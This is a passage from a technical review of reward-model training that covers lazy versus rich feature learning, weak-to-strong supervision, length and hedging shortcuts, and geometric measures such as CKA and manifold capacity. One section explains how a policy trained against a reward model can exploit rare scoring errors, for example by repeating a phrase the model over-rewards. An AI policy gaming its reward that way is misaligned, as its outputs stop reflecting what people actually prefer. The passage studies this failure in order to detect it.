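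The penalty can still be useful. For random batches of B comparisons, its expected value is λ(μ² + V/B), where μ is the overall average score and V is the variance, across comparisons, of the average of each comparison's two scores. The V/B term therefore discourages scores from drifting up for some prompts and down for others, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain. This may be how the penalty narrows the spread of hidden-state lengths.

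With the penalty, these lengths stayed in a similar range across all four tests, but with the plain loss the range varied. Two other losses give some support to the explanation. One pushed preferred scores up and rejected scores down separately, which should increase the spread, and lowered accuracy. The other divided each gap by the size of the two scores, which removes most of the effect of length, and did even worse, so some of the variation in length seems to be useful.

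The penalty improved the two smallest models only slightly, by at most 0.7 points for Llama and about 0.1 for Qwen. Hong and colleagues report that the gains grew with model size within each family.

Varying the initial scale of the head would also test the explanation. With a larger head, the hidden states need to move less, so if their spread causes the failures on new chatbots, a larger head should reduce those failures. Hong and colleagues used the standard scale throughout.

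### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Changing the whole dataset lowered accuracy further in a study of "weak-to-strong" training, in which a small model labels the training data for a larger one. The method stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied it to reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained a small teacher on half of a dataset with its original labels, then trained a larger student on the teacher's probabilities for the other half. For comparison, they also trained a large model on original labels.

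The table shows the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. The last row gives the accuracy of always choosing the longer response, taken from the study's dataset statistics.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large student | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
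| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Longer response | 56% | 59% | 56% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the student did worse than the length rule, and the model with original labels did only slightly better. The same large model reached 72.6 per cent when it trained on Anthropic Helpful itself, so the task was learnable.

The last row also shows that a new dataset doesn't necessarily expose a shortcut. Raters preferred the longer response more often than not in all three datasets, so a model that relied on length would score above chance on each. The study's three harmlessness datasets would be a better test of length, because their preferred response is longer in only 34 to 43 per cent of comparisons. But Le and colleagues didn't test models across the two categories, and people may have good reasons to prefer a short refusal.

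The student's in-distribution improvement over its teacher was a poor predictor of its improvement on other datasets. The Llama student trained on UltraFeedback outscored its teacher by 1.7 points on UltraFeedback, 5.8 on HelpSteer3 and only 0.6 on Anthropic Helpful. A Qwen student trained on the same data was slightly worse than its teacher on UltraFeedback but better on the other two datasets.

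On average, students scored 6.4 points lower on a new dataset than a large model trained directly on it. Training students on the original labels instead of the teacher's still left a gap of 5.2 points, so the teacher's errors accounted for only 1.2. The datasets differ in prompts, labelling methods and response styles (preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful), so the study can't show how much each difference contributed.

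### Limiting how far the features move

Le and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning moves the pretrained features towards patterns specific to one dataset. They added a penalty on the squared distance between the student's hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. In effect, the penalty pushes training towards the lazy regime without changing the initial weights.

For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised accuracy from 75.7 to 77.6 per cent on HelpSteer3, from 54.4 to about 61 per cent on Anthropic Helpful and from 68.7 to 71.8 per cent on UltraFeedback. Stopping early, using a lower LoRA rank and keeping the weights close to their starting values also helped in this setting. On UltraFeedback, the penalty on weights did better than the penalty on hidden states, but it did worse on the other two datasets.

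Stronger penalties generally gave lower accuracy. The researchers tried three strengths, each ten times the last, and the weakest had the best or equal-best accuracy in all nine comparisons. They didn't try a weaker penalty, which might have done better by letting the features change more.

The penalty also failed in one case, when the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful. Changing the penalty's strength or moving it to another layer didn't solve the problem. Keeping features close to the checkpoint doesn't help much if the two datasets reflect different preferences.

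These results are some of the closest evidence from reward models for the prediction that lazier training keeps useful pretrained features. But the penalty acts throughout training, whereas the initial scale sets only the starting point, so a model with a large initial scale could behave differently.

### When training data can determine the scores on a test

The example with new pairings showed that a lookup table needs a chain of comparisons between two responses before it can order them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of "connectivity" that extends this idea to any class of reward models. For two scoring rules f and g that the model could represent, it takes the ratio

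(mean squared difference between their gaps on training comparisons) / (variance of f − g across test responses).

The variance is between responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Connectivity is the smallest ratio for any two rules in the class. Connectivity is zero if two rules give the same gaps throughout the training data but rank test responses differently, in which case the training data provide no basis for choosing between them.

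For a lookup table, connectivity depends only on which responses the training data compare. With ten responses to one prompt, connectivity is 2.2 if every pair is compared equally often. A single chain of nine comparisons gives 0.11, because small errors can build up along the chain. If the responses form two groups with no comparison between them, connectivity is zero, because all the scores in one group could rise together without changing the score gap in any training comparison.

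A network that scores responses from shared features can connect groups of responses even when no comparison links them. If the number of correct facts determines the score in one group, the same weight on that feature also orders responses in the other group. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, if the model can represent the true scores, the mean squared error in its score gaps is at most proportional to 1/connectivity. The model orders a pair correctly if its error is smaller than the true gap, so larger gaps allow larger errors.

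Connectivity also covers shortcuts. In the invented dataset, length and accuracy always favour the same response, so a rule based on either can produce identical gaps in training. The two rules differ on test comparisons where length opposes accuracy, so connectivity to that test is zero for any class that contains both rules, and more training data of the same kind would not change this.

Connectivity doesn't depend on the initial scale, since networks with the same architecture can represent the same rules whatever weights they start from. Initialisation should matter most when connectivity is low, because several rules then fit the labels equally well and training determines which one the network learns. With high connectivity and enough data, networks that fit well should end up with similar scores at any initial scale. An experiment that used only a well-connected test could therefore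 find no effect of initialisation.

### Connectivity measured on real and synthetic data

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the theory on 16 synthetic items, using a small network and measuring accuracy over all pairs, including rarely compared ones. They varied how often the rejected response was strong or weak. Extreme choices in either direction gave low connectivity and low accuracy. High connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, and increasing connectivity made little difference when the true gaps were very small.

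They then trained four linear reward heads on frozen hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset. They evaluated all four heads on the same UltraFeedback test, with labels from a strong existing reward model.

| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
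| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity gave the lowest accuracy. SHP produced the smallest gaps but higher accuracy than either, so gaps alone don't explain the results. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger gaps, although a simpler explanation is that UltraFeedback is the same kind of data as the test set. With only four datasets, many other differences among them could also produce this ordering.

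This experiment is lazy by construction because the hidden states never change. The results show how well each dataset determines a fixed-feature model. Full fine-tuning could build features that connect PKU-SafeRLHF to UltraFeedback better, or fit patterns found only in PKU-SafeRLHF. Repeating the experiment with all weights trainable, at several initial scales, would show which happens.

### Tests in which a shortcut opposes the preference

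Researchers can measure a suspected shortcut by changing one property of a response while keeping its correctness fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this for length with five trained reward models. Each primary-school maths problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words) and a longer version of the correct one (477 words). A model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the short or the long version.

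All five models failed this test, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa was near chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when it was much longer. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was longer. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues suggest that they overcorrected.

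A test for reliance on length should include pairs where the correct response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. If the correct response were always shorter, a model that always preferred the shorter response would get a perfect score. Comparing accuracy on the two kinds of pair gives a better estimate of how much the model relies on length. The test should also use new responses, because a lengthened copy of a training response could trigger a memorised score.

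The researchers ran a similar test on hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer was hedged. All the models also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, even though the hedged answer is less misleading.

At the time, one of the five models led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. When the researchers removed the directions in the hidden state that corresponded to length and hedging, the biases shrank, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not change significantly. So a model can score about the same on a benchmark whether or not it relies on these shortcuts. A benchmark also measures performance on new prompts only if developers have kept its prompts, and close copies of them, out of the training data.

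Hong and colleagues' results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts comparisons by difficulty, show a similar pattern. They trained 8-billion-parameter models with different strengths of the batch penalty and compared them with a published model trained on the same preference data without the penalty.

| Penalty strength λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
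| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 7.9 points and lowered it on easy ones by 6.5, leaving the overall score almost unchanged. This would happen if the penalty weakened the model's use of a cue that favours the preferred response in easy comparisons and the rejected one in hard comparisons. The score of 47.8 per cent also suggests such a cue, because a model that merely missed subtle differences should score at chance, but the score is only slightly below chance.

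In the earlier diagonal network with a few comparisons that contradicted length, changing the initial scale could switch the model from the shortcut to the preference feature. An average score over all held-out comparisons could hide the result of an experiment on initialisation. If length favoured the preferred response in half the comparisons and the other response in the rest, a model that used only length would score 50 per cent, the same as one that had only memorised its training pairs. Reporting the two halves separately would distinguish these models, since the length model would score 100 per cent on the first half and 0 per cent on the second, while the memorising model would score 50 per cent on each.

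### Failures that appear when a policy trains

Training a policy against a reward model favours whatever outputs the model scores highest, so the policy can find errors that are too rare to affect accuracy on a fixed test set.

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the reward model score it above everything else, whatever its quality. About 0.2 per cent of random test comparisons include such a response, and the model gets half of those right by luck, so its accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. Even with 10,000 test comparisons, sampling error would hide this drop. But in best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000, at least one response would contain the phrase 63 per cent of the time, and the model would select it. With reinforcement learning, the policy could learn to use the phrase in every response.

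Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that gives one response an extreme score can be as accurate as one that gives it a moderate score, but the extreme score has much more influence on the policy.

Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one with the batch penalty and one without. In both runs, the policy's score from its own reward model kept rising. Its score from ArmoRM stopped improving in the second half of training without the penalty, but continued to rise with it. ArmoRM had also labelled the reward models' training data, so this result shows better agreement with ArmoRM, but not necessarily with people.

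In another experiment, they trained policies against two of the RM-Bench models, the one without the penalty and the one with λ = 0.001, whose overall accuracies were 70.1 and 70.2 per cent. The policy trained against the plain model wrote responses 3 per cent shorter than the starting policy's, while the policy trained against the regularised model wrote responses 40 per cent shorter. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the responses and the scoring adjusts for length, were 8.4 and 9.0 per cent. Two reward models with almost the same benchmark accuracy therefore produced policies of similar quality but very different response lengths.

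Their accuracy on hard comparisons did differ, at 47.8 and 52.1 per cent. Hong and colleagues cite RM-Bench, which found that hard accuracy correlated most strongly with a policy's later performance, while easy accuracy had almost no correlation with it.

Best-of-n selection is an easier but partial check. When Le and colleagues had their reward models choose among four UltraFeedback responses, the penalty on hidden states improved the choice by an average of 2.2 points over ordinary weak-to-strong training. But selecting from four existing responses applies little optimisation pressure, so it would rarely expose an error as uncommon as the phrase in the example.

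A more demanding test would use new comparisons among the policy's own responses, collected at several points during its training. Policies trained against reward models with different initial scales would produce different responses, so each reward model should also score the other policies' responses. If a reward model ranks those well but ranks its own policy's responses poorly, the policy has probably found errors specific to that reward model.

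## Geometric measures of what changed inside the model

Two reward models with the same held-out accuracy may have reached it in different ways. One might have learned new features, while the other kept its pretrained features and changed only how the head weights them. Researchers can look for this difference by comparing a network's weights, gradients or hidden states before and after training. Most of these measures show how much the network changed, not whether the change was useful. In several experiments, networks whose features changed a great deal did badly on new data.

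### Changes in the weights and the kernel

The simplest measure is the relative weight change, the length of the difference between the final and starting weights divided by the length of the starting weights. In the two-weight network described earlier, it is 0.5 per cent when the weights start at 10 and about 900 per cent when they start at 0.1.

A small weight change can still alter the features substantially if it is concentrated in one direction. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and independent random weights. If training added a response to one input direction as strong as the layer's strongest existing response, the relative weight change would be only about 3 per cent. Large weight changes can also cancel out. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the weights into a hidden layer and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged.

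The change in the tangent kernel is a more direct test of whether training was lazy, because the kernel determines how learning spreads between inputs. Researchers compute the kernel K on a fixed set of inputs and take

‖K_after − K_before‖ / ‖K_before‖,

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A kernel that doubles everywhere has changed by 100 per cent on this measure, even though the same inputs still count as similar. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores such changes in size. It removes the average from each kernel and then takes the cosine between them, so a value of 1 means that the pattern of similarities is the same.

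The tangent kernel takes a lot of computation for a large model, because each input's gradient has one entry per weight. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, therefore use a kernel that takes less, the inner product of the last hidden states. They also show that this kernel can change even when the network hasn't learned the task. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with strong weight decay and a negligible learning rate. Weight decay alone reduced the CKA between the starting and final kernels to 0.20, while accuracy stayed at about 10 per cent, which is chance for ten digits.

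Another experiment made training lazier by dividing the labels by larger constants. The CKA with the starting kernel was 0.07 in the richest run, 0.04 in the middle one and 0.05 in the laziest, so it didn't track how rich the training was.

### Alignment with the labels

Kernel–label alignment compares a network's kernel with an ideal one in which two inputs are similar only if they have the same label. If the labels yᵢ are 1 or −1, the ideal similarity between inputs i and j is yᵢyⱼ. The alignment is the CKA between this ideal kernel and the network's kernel, which can be either the tangent kernel or the kernel of the hidden states.

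The alignment can be low even when a linear readout of the hidden states can label every input correctly. This happens, for example, if there are 100 kinds of input, their hidden states point in 100 perpendicular directions, and half the kinds have the label 1. The alignment is then only 0.1, because the hidden states of two kinds with the same label are no more similar than those of two kinds with different labels.

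High alignment can come from a shortcut. If the preferred responses in a dataset are longer, a hidden state that encodes only length will align well with the labels.

### Effective dimension

A hidden state may contain 4,096 numbers but vary in only a few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many, using the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions:

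(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

For eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5. For ten equal eigenvalues, it is 10. Nam and colleagues instead use the exponential of the entropy, which gives 1.9 in the first case and 10 in the second. Effective dimensions from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Rich training tends to reduce the effective dimension to the minimum the task needs. Nam and colleagues measured values between 10.0 and 10.4 in image classifiers trained on ten classes, and 96 and 100 in two classifiers trained on 100 classes. When they trained a network to output each digit as a single number, its hidden states used only two directions, one of which was constant. A reward model also outputs a single number, so very rich training might compress its hidden states similarly.

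The effective dimension doesn't show what the remaining directions encode. A reward model with a dimension near 1 could represent correctness or length. One direction with a very large variance can also dominate the measure, so that the others barely affect it. If one eigenvalue is 1,000 and 99 others are 1, the participation ratio is 1.2, although the 99 smaller directions might contain all of the model's information about preference.

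Nam and colleagues propose a "low-rank measure" that compares the hidden states with the outputs computed from them. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower values mean richer training. If the output is a single number that depends on one principal direction with variance λ, the measure equals

1 − λ / √(sum of all the squared eigenvalues).

With eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, the measure is 0.015 if the output uses the largest direction and 0.88 if it uses one of the small ones. In the experiment that divided the labels by a constant, the measure rose from 0.05 to 0.11 to 0.56 as training became lazier, as expected. It uses no labels, so researchers can study richness and accuracy separately. However, it would also be low for a frozen network whose hidden states already varied mainly along the direction the output used, so researchers need to compare it with its value before training.

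### Manifold capacity

In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) measure how easily a linear readout can separate groups of hidden states, which they call manifolds. In an image classifier, one manifold might contain the hidden states for pictures of cats and another those for pictures of dogs.

The capacity is defined by projecting the hidden states onto n random dimensions and giving each group a random label of 1 or −1. It is the number of groups divided by the smallest n at which a linear readout can separate the labels at least half the time. Ten groups that need 50 dimensions have a capacity of 0.2, and ten that need 20 have a capacity of 0.5.

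If each group is a single point in general position, the capacity is 2. This classic result gives a baseline for memorisation. A linear reward head on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers could fit about 8,192 comparisons with random labels, even if the features were frozen. Fitting many more would require the features to change.

Repeating the projection for every n is slow, so Chou and colleagues estimate the capacity directly from the hidden states. They also use an approximation that shows what determines it:

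capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D.

The radius R is roughly how widely a group spreads relative to its centre's distance from the origin. D is the number of directions in which the group varies. Both measures give the most weight to the points that limit how well a readout can separate the groups.

| Radius R | Dimension D | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.4 |
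| 0.5 | 25 | 0.2 |

The top and bottom rows have the same capacity but very different shapes, so the radius and dimension are worth reporting too. The groups' positions also matter, because groups are harder to separate when their centres point in similar directions.

### How capacity compares with the older measures

Chou and colleagues varied the richness of training by multiplying the network's output by a constant, as in the theory of lazy training. They treated the inverse of this constant, called the inverse scale factor, as the true degree of feature learning, with larger values meaning richer training. They also subtracted the network's initial output and adjusted the loss so that the constant didn't change the speed of training.

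They trained two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and measured capacity on 50 test images from each of the ten classes. Richer training gave higher capacity in both networks.

They compared the measures more closely in a network with one hidden layer of 1,500 units, which learned to label 100 random clouds of points. The readout stayed frozen, so all the learning happened in the hidden layer. Across eight scale factors, capacity distinguished the settings better than accuracy, weight change or alignment with the labels.

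They also prove that, in very wide networks with a frozen random readout, capacity after one gradient step increases with the learning rate, and accuracy increases with capacity. The proof covers only a single step and only accuracy on the training task, so it can't show whether richer training makes the features too specialised for other tasks.

The comparison uses the scale factor as ground truth, but the scale factor controls how strongly training changes the features, not how useful they are. If richer training also produces better features on a task, capacity could track the scale factor because it reflects either the amount of change or the quality of the features. Separating these explanations requires tasks where richer training makes the features worse.

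The radius and dimension reveal differences that a single richness score would miss. As the networks with one hidden layer moved from lazy to richer training, the radius and dimension both shrank. In the richest runs, the dimension kept falling but the radius grew. The geometry of VGG-11 also kept changing after its training and test accuracy levelled off. Its groups first contracted, then became more aligned with one another, and later moved apart. Two reward models measured at different stages of training could therefore look different even if they were equally rich, which is another reason to compare them at the same training loss.

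### Networks that start with good features

Measures of change can't show how useful the features were before training. To test measures of initial feature quality, Chou and colleagues gave networks point clouds of different dimensions. Clouds with more dimensions are harder to separate, so the network starts with poorer features for the task. Capacity before training gave the correct ranking of the starting features, while alignment between hidden states and labels put them in the wrong order.

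The researchers found a similar effect in recurrent networks trained on simulated decision tasks from neuroscience. They varied the rank of the starting recurrent weights but kept their overall size the same. Networks with low-rank starting weights changed more during training, both in their weights and in their capacity. But on a task that involved judging noisy signals, the low-rank networks started with less capacity and all the networks finished with about the same amount. The low-rank networks reached that capacity differently, with a larger radius and a smaller dimension than the high-rank networks.

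The same could happen with reward models built on different checkpoints. A model whose capacity rises from 0.40 to 0.45 has learned fewer new features than one whose capacity rises from 0.10 to 0.40, but its hidden states still end up more separable. Anyone comparing checkpoints would need to report capacity before and after training.

A network can generalise well even when its features don't change. Nam and colleagues trained only the last layer of a convolutional network on MNIST, and it reached 96.8 per cent accuracy on test images, compared with 99.1 per cent when they trained every layer. A small change in the features is therefore not evidence that a network has memorised its training data.

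### When richer training harms transfer

Chou and colleagues also tested whether features learned on CIFAR-10 were useful for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and contains none of the CIFAR-10 images. They froze each network, trained a new linear readout on CIFAR-100 and measured its test accuracy.

Accuracy on classes outside CIFAR-10 improved as training on CIFAR-10 became richer, up to an inverse scale factor of about 0.1, but fell sharply at about 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted versions of its images didn't fall in the same way, so testing only on the original classes would not have revealed the drop.

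Chou and colleagues call this regime "ultra-rich", but a factor of 1 leaves the output at its ordinary scale, so the drop didn't require an unusual multiplier. Unlike reward models, though, the networks started from random weights and trained on squared loss, with initial learning rates of 1 for VGG-11 and 0.2 for ResNet-18.

The capacity of the CIFAR-100 groups changed along with the accuracy, falling in both networks but for different reasons. In VGG-11, the groups' radius grew, and the variation within one group became more aligned with the centres of others. In ResNet-18, the groups' dimension grew. One possible cause, based on Nam and colleagues' results, is that a richly trained CIFAR-10 network uses only about ten directions and may therefore have discarded distinctions that the new classes need.

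A reward model could lose even more, because its score needs only one direction in its hidden states. Its accuracy on familiar comparisons might stay high while its hidden states stopped representing other properties of the responses. That could matter when a policy starts to write unfamiliar responses, or when a developer trains a new head for different preferences. The CIFAR experiment suggests testing this by training reward models at several initial scales, freezing them, and fitting a new head to each on a second preference dataset. If extreme richness has the same effect, accuracy on the second dataset should rise and then fall as richness increases.

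### Large changes without useful features

In one experiment, Nam and colleagues wrote the correct label of each MNIST training image into its first ten pixels, but put random labels there in the test images. A network could fit the training set using either this shortcut or the digit itself. In another experiment, they shuffled some or all of the labels of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The table gives the results. Lower values of the low-rank measure mean richer training.

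| Experiment | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Low-rank measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in pixels, all layers trained | 100% | 10.0% | 0.009 |
| Labels in pixels, last layer trained | 98.7% | 74.4% | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, no labels shuffled | 100% | 95.0% | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% shuffled | 100% | 66.1% | 0.042 |
| CIFAR-10, all shuffled | 100% | 9.5% | 0.034 |

In the pixel experiment, the network with all its layers trained relied on the labels written in pixels and did no better than chance when those labels were random. The network with only its last layer trained couldn't build features around those pixels, so it had to use the whole image and generalised much better.

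The network trained on fully shuffled labels could fit them only by memorising, because the images gave no information about the labels. But its low-rank measure was nearly the same as that of the network trained on correct labels. Rich training can therefore produce useful features, shortcuts or memorisation, and a measure of richness alone doesn't show which of them it produced.

*Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) makes a more general version of this criticism. It distinguishes the strength of feature learning (how much the representations change) from its quality (how the change affects generalisation), and argues that the two are decoupled and that existing definitions measure only strength. For reward models, one way to estimate quality would be to compare the held-out accuracy of a fully trained model with that of a model trained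 on fixed features from the same checkpoint. If the fully trained model did no better, its feature changes, however large, wouldn't have helped on that test.

### Principal components of preference

Reward data have no classes like "cat" and "dog", so it is better to apply geometric measures to the difference vector for each comparison, which is the preferred response's hidden state minus the rejected one's. Treating all preferred responses as one class and all rejected responses as another would mix differences between prompts with differences between responses, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between responses.

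In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied principal component analysis to difference vectors from about 550,000 comparisons. They kept the underlying models frozen and used each component as a reward head. They aimed to find separate kinds of preference, such as safety and humour, that a developer could combine to suit a particular user.

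The component with the largest variance did about as well as a trained head on RewardBench. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the component was correct on 73.5 per cent of comparisons and the trained head on 73.3 per cent. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 86.9 and 86.2 per cent.

Other components did better on particular kinds of preference. With Gemma, the best component for humour scored 96.4 per cent, while the trained head scored 69.0. The component scores are inflated because Luo and colleagues used the test results to pick the best of 100 components, and each category had little more than 80 examples. But if all 100 had performed at chance, the best would typically have scored about 65 per cent, so selection alone can't explain the humour result.

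The labels have little influence on these components, which mainly describe how pairs of responses differ rather than which response people preferred. Reversing a label reverses the difference vector, but principal component analysis without centring gives the same components for a vector and its reverse. Centring the vectors, as Luo and colleagues do in their derivation, subtracts their average, which points from rejected to preferred responses, and so removes most of what the labels have in common.

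Their derivation also doesn't show that the components are linked to the Bradley–Terry loss, so the case for the method depends on the experiments. The derivation contains an unspecified constant that works out to −1/4, and with that value the only solution to their equation is a vector of zeros.

The largest component may have worked well because both models had already been trained as reward models, which might have stretched their hidden states along the direction that determined the score. Repeating the analysis on the checkpoints from before reward training would test this.

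### Comparing training pairs with held-out pairs

Researchers could also look for memorisation by measuring difference vectors separately on training and held-out pairs. Hong and colleagues found that the distance between preferred and rejected hidden states grew during reward training. If this distance grew much more on training pairs than on held-out pairs, the model would probably have learned features specific to its training data.

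The earlier example illustrates what to expect. Each comparison has a shared feature of size 1 and a unique feature of size 10, and a new comparison also has its own unique feature. In a diagonal linear network, the difference vector contains these features after the first layer scales them. The table gives the vector's length and the reward gap for two sizes of training set. The large scale is a starting weight of 10, and the very small scale is the limit as the starting weight approaches zero.

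| Comparisons | Initial scale | Length, training | Length, new | Gap, training | Gap, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Large | 142 | 142 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 20 | Very small | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Large | 142 | 142 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | Very small | 3.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When trained on five comparisons, the network with a very small initial scale memorises them by amplifying the unique features of the training pairs. Its difference vectors are long on those pairs and close to zero on new ones. When trained on 20 comparisons, the same network learns the shared feature, so its difference vectors are as long on new pairs as on training pairs.

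The networks with a large initial scale also memorise, as seen in their small reward gaps on new comparisons, but this can't be detected from the lengths of their difference vectors. Their features barely change, so they store the labels through tiny adjustments that hardly affect the hidden states. Similar geometry on training and held-out pairs therefore doesn't rule out memorisation. Researchers would also need to compare the reward gaps or measure counterfactual memorisation directly.

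The other measures would need some changes before they could apply to difference vectors. These adaptations are proposals, and the details could affect the results:

- For alignment with the labels, researchers should reverse a random half of the difference vectors and give those pairs the label −1. If every vector runs from the rejected response to the preferred one, all the labels are 1, and the centring step in CKA removes them completely.
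- For manifold capacity, each group could contain comparisons that people decided for the same reason, such as correctness or politeness. A high capacity would mean that a linear head could reward any combination of these properties. The groups should be small samples, because noisy labels could make larger ones impossible to separate.
- For effective dimension and the low-rank measure, the training and held-out samples should be the same size. A small sample can't vary in more directions than it has comparisons, so unequal samples could create a difference that has nothing to do with memorisation.

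Each measurement should also include the pretrained checkpoint, since a difference between two reward models might have existed before either saw a comparison.

Geometric measures, like accuracy tests, can separate a preference feature from a shortcut only with comparisons where the two conflict. Suppose the preferred response always has 1 unit more correctness, and is 2 units longer in ordinary comparisons but 2 units shorter in conflicting ones. If a model's hidden states encode only correctness, the average difference vector between preferred and rejected responses points the same way in both sets, with a cosine of 1. If they encode only length, the vector reverses, with a cosine of −1. If they keep both features at their original sizes, as in a lazy model, the cosine is −0.6. The head then determines which response scores higher, so we can't tell from the hidden states alone whether the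 model relies on the shortcut.
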